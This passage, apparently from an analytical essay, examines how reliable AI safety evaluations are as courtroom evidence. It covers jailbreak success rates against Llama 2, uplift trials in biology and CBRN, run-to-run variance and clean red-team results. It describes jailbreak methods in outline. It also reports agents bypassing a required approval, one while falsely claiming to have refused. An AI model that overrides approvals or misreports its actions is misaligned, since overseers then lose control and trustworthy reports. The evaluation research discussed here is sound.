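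The threat model and a rule for combining repeated attempts at the same goal together define the target quantity, which is the probability that attackers of the specified kind would achieve a goal drawn at random from the specified population. Nobody can observe this probability directly. The attack success rate estimates it, using a finite list of prompts to represent all the goals and a fallible grader to approximate the true standard of success.

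Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be compared only if their target quantities are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its target. In medicine, for example, comparing three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one would be unfair however many patients were enrolled.

Their main example is a comparison of this kind. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tested two ways of getting past the refusals of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Their own method, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its next word, scored 89%. An established method, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request, scored 31%.

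For the established method, the researchers took one response to each harmful prompt. For their own, they took eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and a separate grader decided whether it was harmful. The 31% therefore estimates how often a single response succeeds, while the 89% is roughly an estimate of how often at least one response in 392 does.

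The difference is large even when the model and the prompt stay the same. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of the 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

| Chance of success per response | Chance of at least one success in 392 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 32% |
| 1% | 98% |

To find out how much the counting rule mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful prompts, drawing 49 responses to each prompt at every setting. The success rate for single responses stayed around 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the output became more random.

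An invented example shows how the same single-response rate can go with very different results over 49 tries. If 20 prompts in 100 always work and the other 80 never do, the single-response rate is 20%, and 20% of prompts work at least once in 49 tries. If every prompt instead works a fifth of the time, the single-response rate is again 20%, but nearly every prompt will work at least once in 49 tries. More random settings moved the models some way towards the second pattern by giving many prompts that would otherwise never work a small chance of working.

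They also took 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had published and gave each one to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with no attack technique. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 attack techniques in the original study had scored 88% on that model, although with a different grader.

Either way of counting can be appropriate, depending on the threat. Somebody who wants a fraudulent email can read fifty drafts and send the best one, so a best-of-many rate describes that threat fairly well. The same rate could overstate the threat from a novice with 392 sets of laboratory instructions, only one of which works, because the novice may be unable to tell which one it is. An expert would have to choose the rule that fits the person whose conduct is in dispute and state how many tries it allows.

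A rate can also fail as a measurement when the prompts don't ask for anything forbidden. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts in each of 16 categories, intending them to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. In some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the prompts without any attack, but these rates are less alarming given what the prompts ask. One prompt in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues could find no reasonable reading of the policies that forbids an answer.

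They then compared each of the ten prompts on political activities with OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly break the policy for one prompt and clearly not for two. The other seven were borderline. Many of the prompts began with "Can you", so a model could truthfully say yes without doing anything forbidden. Llama 3, a later Meta model, refused the only prompt that was a clear violation.

Chu and colleagues reported an attack success rate of over 80% for this category on two OpenAI models. An expert who repeated that figure in court as a rate of policy violations would be badly wrong. A larger sample of similar prompts would only have narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong quantity.

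### Do high scores mean that people get more help?

Models do very well on written biology tests. On one test of practical virology problems, a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. To find out whether such a model would help a novice, researchers have to give it to some novices and withhold it from others. The increase in what people can do with the model's help is called uplift.

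In its own trials, Anthropic found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as eight to ten people.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them computer-based problems from eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Some could use the web and several leading models, while others could use only the web. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, with an odds ratio of 4.16 and a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

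Zhang and colleagues describe a rise in accuracy from 5% to 17% as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the phrase. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares successes with failures. Accuracy itself rose to about 3.4 times its earlier level, so an expert who tells a jury "four times" is likely to be corrected.

The result broadly agrees with the benchmark scores. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts without it. But the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so a model's own score can overstate what its users will achieve with it. The AI group also had no advantage on a long virology design task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect this was because participants didn't have to search for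 the paper, which the models would have helped them do.

The study was only partly randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, and the other 47 typically did one task under one condition. All participants knew whether they had AI, which is unavoidable in this kind of trial, and this may have affected how hard they tried.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with the web alone or with the web and the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

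Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the AI group's success rate divided by the other group's) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters, making no difference, or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

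A developer's expert might cite this trial as evidence that AI does not help novices, but the trial had a high risk of false reassurance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work proved much harder. With so few successes, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it would have missed a real doubling about 64% of the time.

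A plaintiff could also use the same trial. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Of those with AI, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059), but passed it (P = 0.025) when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly every session. An analysis of all the tasks together, devised after the results were in, put the improvement at 1.42 times, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

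With so many results, each side could find one that supported its case. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a much stricter threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, and neither cell-growing result meets it. The core-task result deserves the most weight because Hong and colleagues named it their main outcome before the trial began, but its interval is too wide to support firm conclusions.

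One explanation for the poor results is that laboratory work depends on skills that text cannot teach. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND tested this by going back through the participants' notebooks and chats. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), examines a task in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right fragments. Only 12 of them went on to make the correct DNA, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

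But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice at a step that needed no manual skill. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so newer models would not necessarily raise the overall success rate to 41%. But the 2025 trial's result is a poor guide to what novices could do with a current model.

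The largest study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), tested planning. It reports results from 527 non-experts who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only the web, and some wrote a plan with the web and then revised it with the model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

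The researchers counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test. Biology, with 139 participants, showed no material uplift. The strict rule makes false alarms less likely but false reassurances more likely, since a model that helps people write a plan but not revise one would not count as providing material uplift.

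Their study also recorded how good the model's instructions were, but this was a poor guide to whether the instructions helped. Graders rated them as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans improved materially. An expert could therefore correctly testify that the model could give expert-level instruction in chemistry, but would be wrong, by the study's own test, to infer that it materially improved non-experts' plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the plans' grades are specialists' predictions of what would have happened.

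The computer-based study supports what the benchmark scores suggest, but the laboratory trial and the biology plans do not. The review suggests that AI may help more with digital analysis than with physical work, although the studies also differed in their participants, models and tasks. Test designers are trying to make their tests better reflect laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, because tests based on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of real laboratory results.

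All three studies compared AI with the web. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a small trial that compared a new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant, and the developer treated it as one piece of evidence among others. The choice of comparison could decide a case. A model might help a novice much more than the web does, but no more than a rival model that anyone can use. A plaintiff would want the comparison with the web, and a defendant would say that the attacker could have used the rival model.

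### Can a capability have an error rate at all?

A sceptic could object that a test for dangerous capability cannot be in error because there is no true value for its result to match. A cartridge case came from a particular gun whatever anyone believes, but nobody can open up a model and find its "capability to assist a biological attack".

Jo and Wilson (2026) give this objection some support in *Position*, arguing that a score is evidence of capability only under a theory of what capability is, which evaluators seldom state. Most evaluators average scores across questions, which treats every question as equally informative. Another approach, common in educational testing, accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Under that approach, two models with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability estimates.

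A third theory treats ability as a set of separate skills. It allows for a slip, when a candidate has the skills for a question but gets it wrong, and for a guess, when a candidate lacks them but gets it right. Nobody can observe the skills directly, so the slip and guess rates depend on the theory too, even though they closely resemble the two error rates a court would want. Jo and Wilson add that theories designed for people usually assume that mistakes are random and average out, whereas a model may fail systematically because of a question's wording or the surrounding context.

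The objection succeeds against an expert who says only that a model "has a dangerous capability". It fails against narrower claims, such as the claim that a particular version of a model, given certain tools and two hours per attempt, solves on average at least half of the tasks in a fixed collection. That claim is either true or false, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running more attempts. The laboratory trial likewise tested whether novices using mid-2025 models would complete a defined set of tasks more often, and its researchers could calculate the chance of missing an effect of a given size.

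Errors are easier to count when the expert makes a narrower claim, but that claim is also further from what the parties dispute. The measured error rate does not cover the inference from performance on the tasks to danger.

### Whether the evidence fits the dispute

American courts examine that further step as a question of "fit." In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court said that expert testimony must bear on a question actually in dispute. It gave the example that knowledge of the moon's phases can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark. Without some further scientific link, the same knowledge, though just as reliable, cannot help the jury decide whether a person was unusually likely to behave irrationally that night.

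*General Electric v. Joiner* shows how this can defeat an expert who relies on several studies. The infant mice had received massive doses of the chemicals by injection, while Robert Joiner was an adult electrician with far less exposure. The experts also cited studies of factory workers. In one, the researchers were unwilling to say that the chemicals caused the extra deaths, and in another the increase in lung cancer was not statistically significant. The Court reasoned that an expert's say-so was not enough to bridge the analytical gap between the studies and the conclusion, though it did not find that the studies were bad.

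A plaintiff's expert would face the same difficulty in using the computer-based study to argue that a chatbot would enable novices to build a biological weapon, because the participants answered questions and wrote code but never handled a virus. A developer's expert would also face it in using the laboratory trial to argue that a model released in late 2026 is harmless, because that trial tested older models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating any single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

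The laboratory tasks may not match the threat either. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, an attacker might avoid the steps that most of the novices failed. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do without help from the organisers.

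Safeguards also affect fit. Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that block dangerous requests, which makes sense for measuring what the underlying models can contribute. But a product liability suit is about the product as sold, including its filters. In the computer-based study, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This finding is more relevant to such a suit, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because participants may have had difficulty and not mentioned it.

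## How much does the result change when the same test is run again?

If an expert testifies that a model solves 40% of a fixed set of tasks, the other side will probably get a different number when it runs the set again, perhaps 36% or 45%, even with the same model and tools and no mistakes. This run-to-run variance is the easiest error in an AI evaluation to measure, since the evaluators only have to repeat the test. But repeating the test doesn't measure the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is often at least as large.

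### Why one prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually picks the next one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens.

In a chatbot, randomly picking an unusual token may change only the wording of the answer. But an agent acts on what it writes, so the effects can build up. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how one different token can lead to a different command, which returns a different result and so affects every later step. In a hacking task, one attempt might find the flaw in the web server within minutes while another spends its two hours guessing passwords.

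A model often gives different outputs when the same test is run again, even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the total of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in different orders produced 102 different totals, all close to zero.

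Companies process customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), names the changing load on the servers as the main reason answers vary at temperature zero. A tester's result can therefore depend on how busy the developer's servers were during the test.

Rounding matters only when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a higher probability than "have" on one set-up, but on another it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The researchers ran four small open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On one set of competition maths problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 9.15 percentage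 points across the 12 combinations, compared with about 1 point on a larger set.

More precise arithmetic reduced the 9.15-point variation to zero. An expert can therefore remove nearly all of this variation when running an open model on their own machines, but not when using a commercial model through the developer's service.

Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the test measures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against doing it merely to steady the results. At zero, a model that would otherwise get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time gets it right every time, and one that would get it right 40% of the time gets it wrong every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that one model solved 31.4% of coding tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. If attackers would use the model at its usual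 setting, the lower figure understates what it could do for them, even if repeated tests reproduce it.

### Which tasks, and which outputs

If a second team wrote its own fifty hacking tasks, the model would get a different score on them even if its outputs never varied. A score is therefore uncertain because of the outputs that the model happened to produce and also because of the tasks that the evaluators happened to choose. Miller separates the two. For n tasks that the model attempts K times each, the variance of the average score is

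variance = (between + within/K) / n

Here "between" measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and "within" measures how much its results differ across repeated attempts at the same task. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

Suppose a model attempts 50 tasks once each and solves 20, a score of 40%. Because each task ends in success or failure, the total variance per task is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Dividing by 50 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 6.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54%.

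More runs shrink only the "within" part. If half of the 0.24 lies within tasks and the score stays at 40%, they have the following effect:

| Runs of each task | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 points | 26% to 54% |
| 2 | 6.0 points | 28% to 52% |
| 10 | 5.1 points | 30% to 50% |
| Unlimited | 4.9 points | 30% to 50% |

Running each of 50 tasks ten times takes 500 attempts and leaves a standard error of 5.1 points. Writing another 50 tasks and running all 100 once would lower it to 4.9 points with only 100 attempts, though for a cyber evaluation, good new tasks may cost far more than repeat runs. Evaluators who run every task only once cannot tell how much of the variance comes from differences between tasks and how much from differences between runs, so they cannot know whether new tasks or repeat runs would help more.

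Whether the choice of tasks counts as a source of uncertainty depends on what the expert claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the particular questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. A difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

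In the hypothetical network evaluation from the beginning, the model tried each of 40 tasks five times and succeeded in 116 of the 200 attempts (58%), against a danger threshold of 50%. We again assume that half the variance lies within tasks.

| What the expert assumes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 independent attempts | 3.5 points | 51% to 65% |
| 40 tasks that represent many similar ones | 6.0 points | 46% to 70% |
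| Only these 40 tasks matter | 2.5 points | 53% to 63% |

Miller warns against treating the attempts as 200 independent results, because five attempts at one task provide less information about other tasks than single attempts at five tasks would. Both of the other intervals are defensible. An expert could testify with some confidence that the model solves more than half of these 40 tasks. For hacking tasks of this kind in general, the interval includes rates below the threshold, and an expert who made the broader claim without widening the interval would overstate what the method supports.

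For the narrow claim, the evaluators can calculate something that a court would recognise as an error rate. Suppose the model's long-run success rate on the 40 tasks is really 45%, so that any score of 50% or more is a false alarm. If the rate is really 55%, any score below 50% is a false reassurance. With half the variance within tasks, the chances are roughly these:

| True rate on the 40 tasks | Error | One run of each task | Five runs of each task |
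|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | False alarm | 25% | 3% |
| 55% | False reassurance | 13% | 2% |

False alarms are more common here because the developer treats a score of exactly 50% as dangerous. The figures also depend on how far the true rate is from the threshold. A model whose true rate was 49.9% would set off a false alarm about half the time, however often the evaluators repeated the test. An expert would therefore have to give error rates for several possible true rates.

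### Tasks that share a source

The formula above assumes that each task is drawn independently from the wider population. But evaluators often write tasks in groups, such as five ways into the same web server or six questions about the same virus. A model that can analyze the server correctly will probably do well on all five tasks, so they provide less information than five unrelated ones.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which is the number by which grouping multiplies the variance:

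design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ (rho) is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Grouping does not increase the standard error if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, each group provides only as much information as a single task. The formula also applies to repeated attempts at one task. Five attempts with a ρ of 0.5 have a design effect of 3, which is why the standard error in the hypothetical evaluation rose from 3.5 to 6.0 points.

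Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ in two real tests. For a small open model on school maths problems made by changing the details in a set of templates, ρ was about 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, in which AI agents fix reported faults in 12 real software projects, ρ was only about 0.04, because tasks from the same project were not much more alike than tasks from different ones. The table applies these values, and one in between, to the model that solved 20 of 50 tasks, assuming the tasks came in ten groups of five.

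| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of separate tasks | 95% interval around 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50 | 26% to 54% |
| 0.04 | 1.2 | 43 | 25% to 55% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 23 | 20% to 60% |
| 0.74 | 4.0 | 13 | 13% to 67% |

A confidence interval can be far too narrow if it ignores groups of related questions. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from 100 templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, but the ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide as before and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

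Miller proposes estimating how strongly results within a group move together and widening the standard error to match. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was about three times the uncorrected one. The correction works badly when there are few groups. Qiu tried a similar correction, which resamples whole projects, on sets of 40 coding tasks. When the tasks came from two projects, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 53% of the time. When the tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained it, because differences between projects can't be estimated from a single project.

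Qiu got much better intervals by taking ρ from earlier results. For the coding tasks, results from ten other AI systems were enough to bring coverage to 94% or 95%, even for sets drawn from a single project. A developer that has kept task-by-task results from its older models could do the same for its cyber evaluations. An opponent who suspects the published interval is too narrow could ask for those records before trial.

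### When the test is small

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. Averages follow that curve closely when they come from thousands of independent questions. Tests of advanced capabilities often have only dozens of questions, because experts have to write and check each one.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated many small tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. The usual 95% confidence intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. When a model fails or solves every question, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, as if there were no uncertainty.

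They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which starts by assuming that every accuracy is equally likely and updates that assumption with the results. For 20 successes in 50, the choice hardly matters, because the usual formula gives 26% to 54% and the Wilson formula gives 28% to 54%. If a model solves 2 of 20 biology tasks, the usual formula gives −3% to 23%, although accuracy can't be negative, and the Wilson formula gives 3% to 30%. A developer who wanted to keep the upper limit below 25% would pass with the usual formula and fail with the Wilson formula.

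The Wilson formula assumes that tasks are independent, so it doesn't account for grouped questions. In the simulations of small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals. NIST's report uses a related method, a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system. The regression produced narrower intervals than simple averaging on data from 22 leading models, but it requires more assumptions, each of which an opposing expert could challenge.

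So far, official guidance leaves most of these decisions to the evaluator. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft guide in early 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to run several trials of each item and report their uncertainty. It does not say how many trials to run, and its scope excludes agent tests and red teaming, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents. If a judge asks whether standards control the number of runs in a hacking evaluation, the answer is that evaluators mostly choose the number themselves.

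### How much agents vary in practice

Bjarnason and colleagues say that scores in research papers, model releases and public rankings typically come from a single run of each task. To measure how much scores vary between runs, they took three models, two programs for running them as agents and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first few percent of the text.

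The gap of a few points came from a test with 500 tasks. Random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a similar test with 50 would vary about three times as much. A standard deviation of 1.5 points, which several of the combinations had, would become nearly 5.

Their results also show that an average is a poor guide to repeated use. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. As with attack success rates, the right figure depends on how many tries the attacker would get.

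A test's overall score can stay nearly the same across runs while the results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five repeats of a test in which a mid-range model wrote software. The overall quality index had a standard deviation of less than 1 point on a scale of 100. The agent passed 15 of the 32 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had varying results on the other 16. An expert could fairly call the index stable, but opposing counsel could still question the result on any of those 16 scenarios. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 on the same claim in another.

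Some agents are more consistent. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran the model Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks. Astra fully solved 42 of them every time, two of them four times and the other six never. Only about 7% of the variance in these results comes from differences between runs of the same task. More runs would therefore add almost no information, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

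The within-task share can therefore be half the variance or almost none of it, so an expert cannot apply the share measured on one test to another. These agents were writing code and operating office software, so for testimony about cyberattacks or biological weapons, the evaluators would need to run the specific evaluation repeatedly on the model at issue.

### Damage that comes and goes

Run-to-run variance matters most when the expert's claim rests on a single run. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) studied this variance with AgentRelBench, a test published in August 2026 that gives AI agents access to a simulated company's database. The 20 tasks come from customer service and IT support. In the main task, the agent needs a committee's approval before changing a system, and it should stop and wait.

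Khurdi restored the database before every run and compared its contents before and after. A run counted as damaging if the agent made a change outside its task that could not properly be undone, such as deleting someone else's record or bypassing the required approval. No language model took part in the grading. In 12 of 16 runs, one Llama model made the unapproved change while stating that it had refused, so a grader who read only the transcript would have marked those runs as safe.

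Across 2,128 runs of nine models, no model caused damage on every run of any task. The worst pair of model and task caused damage in 12 of 16 runs. Running each task once is therefore a poor way to find the dangerous pairs. In the development pool (the models Khurdi used while building the test), 13 pairs caused damage, and a single run of one of these pairs caused no damage 80% of the time on average.

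For models that had played no part in building the test, the figure was 57.5%, but this is an average of only five pairs. Khurdi had decided beforehand that he would need at least eight, and he calls the result underpowered. Giving more weight to pairs that caused more damage lowers the figure to 49.4%. He treats the 80% as the main result because he had committed to that in advance, but he acknowledges that the 57.5% depends less on his own design choices.

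The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage on one of the 20 tasks, compared with seven for the smallest model. On that task it made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs (16%), with a 95% interval of 5% to 33%. At that rate, a tester who ran the task once would miss the problem 84% of the time. Khurdi calculates that a tester would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

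These figures do not show how often agents do damage in ordinary work. Khurdi designed the tasks to cause damage some of the time, because tasks that always or never cause it show little about variation. All the tasks ran in one simulated environment, at one temperature. The figures also do not rule out agents that fail the same way every time. None of the five pairs from the models kept out of development did so, but up to 45% of such pairs still could.

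Even so, the Opus result shows why a repeat test can mislead a court. Suppose a plaintiff produces the log of a run in which the model made the unapproved change, and the developer's expert repeats the task once without incident. At the rate Khurdi measured, a properly conducted repeat would show no unapproved change about five times in six, so the expert's run is almost no evidence against the log, although counsel may present it as a failure to reproduce the plaintiff's result. If the expert ran the task another 100 times and saw no damage, the parties would have good reason to ask whether they had tested the same model under the same conditions.

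## What does it show when testers find nothing, or find one failure?

Developers often report that a model produced no harmful output in any of a set of tests. If a model fails at a constant rate p and the n tries are independent, its chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)^n. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so testers who see no failures in n tries can put the rate below 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

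AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but a model with a 0.57% failure rate would give about 5,700 harmful answers to a million similar requests.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate" and list recent examples. One study found no cases of a particular misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, which puts the rate below about 1 in 930. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's published safety report on the model, gives one result as 0.0% of samples. A reader needs the number of samples to turn that into an upper limit.

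A lawyer attacking a clean result will also ask how often a dangerous model would have passed the same test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for several sizes of test:

| True failure rate | 520 tries | 2,100 tries | 10,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 12% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
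| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 81% | 37% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 98% | 90.5% | 37% |

A model that fails on average once in 1,000 tries will get through a 520-prompt test with no failures 59% of the time. That 59% is the test's false reassurance rate, and an expert can calculate it before anyone runs the test. But someone first has to decide what failure rate would be dangerous, and that rate may be very different for insults than for help with nerve agents.

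Both calculations assume that the tries are independent. If the 520 prompts come in groups of 25 paraphrases whose results are even weakly related, the design effect can raise the upper limit from 0.57% to roughly 2%. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean result therefore puts no limit on failures in ordinary use unless the expert can show that the test results carry over to it. Because the queries came from ordinary users, the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks.

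### How far a clean result should move the odds

Courts have already met the likelihood ratio in DNA cases, and Kaur applies it to AI testing. The expert first describes two versions of the model, a dangerous one that fails at rate p1 and an acceptable one that fails at a lower rate p0. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance that the dangerous version would produce it, divided by the chance that the acceptable version would:

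likelihood ratio = [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n

A clean result multiplies a person's prior odds that the model is the dangerous version by this ratio. If the dangerous version has a failure rate of 0.001 and the acceptable one 0.0005, they would pass all 520 prompts 59% and 77% of the time respectively, so the ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. Someone who started at 50% should now put the chance of danger at about 44%. The result favours the acceptable version by 1.3 to 1, compared with a ratio of 49 million to 1 for the DNA result in *Gissantaner*.

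One failure in the 520 tries would have multiplied the odds of danger by 1.54, raising the chance from 50% to about 61%. That would have been somewhat stronger evidence than the clean result, but the comparison changes with the failure rates. The next table shows this by restating Kaur's results as multipliers of the odds, with the acceptable version always failing half as often as the dangerous one.

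| Failure rate of the dangerous version | Odds of danger after no failures in 520 | Odds of danger after one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
| 0.5% | × 0.27 | × 0.54 |
| 0.1% | × 0.77 | × 1.54 |
| 0.01% | × 0.97 | × 1.95 |
| 0.001% | × 0.997 | × 1.99 |

In a test of this size, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the dangerous version fails more often than about 1 time in 750, and weaker if it fails less often. In the top two rows, even a single failure favours the developer. A version that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 tries, and the acceptable version two or three times, so a single failure is closer to what the acceptable version would produce.

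Kaur also works out how many prompts a developer needs, with no failures, to support various claims:

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of danger fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
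| The odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench is large enough to support the first three claims at a rate of 1%, but none of them at 0.1%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so for rates below 0.1%, none of the eight sets can support more than an upper limit. How far the odds must fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is dangerous, and thinks releasing a dangerous model would be a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, needs the hundredfold fall.

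A developer who claims that a new model fails half as often as the old one needs still more data. Testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance is about 23%.

The harm rates in all these calculations are assumptions, because developers have published few real ones. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary and traces its core to a 1983 medical article. The choice of hypotheses is also open to dispute. If an opposing expert defined an acceptable model as one that never fails, rather than one that fails half as often, the ratio for the same clean result on 520 prompts would fall from 0.77 to 0.59.

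### What counts as one try

Suppose a red-teamer sends a model 100 messages, changing each one in response to the last refusal, and gets nothing harmful. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 3% if the messages were independent, but they are not. If the red-teamer started with a bad idea and spent the day refining it, all 100 messages were likely to be refused.

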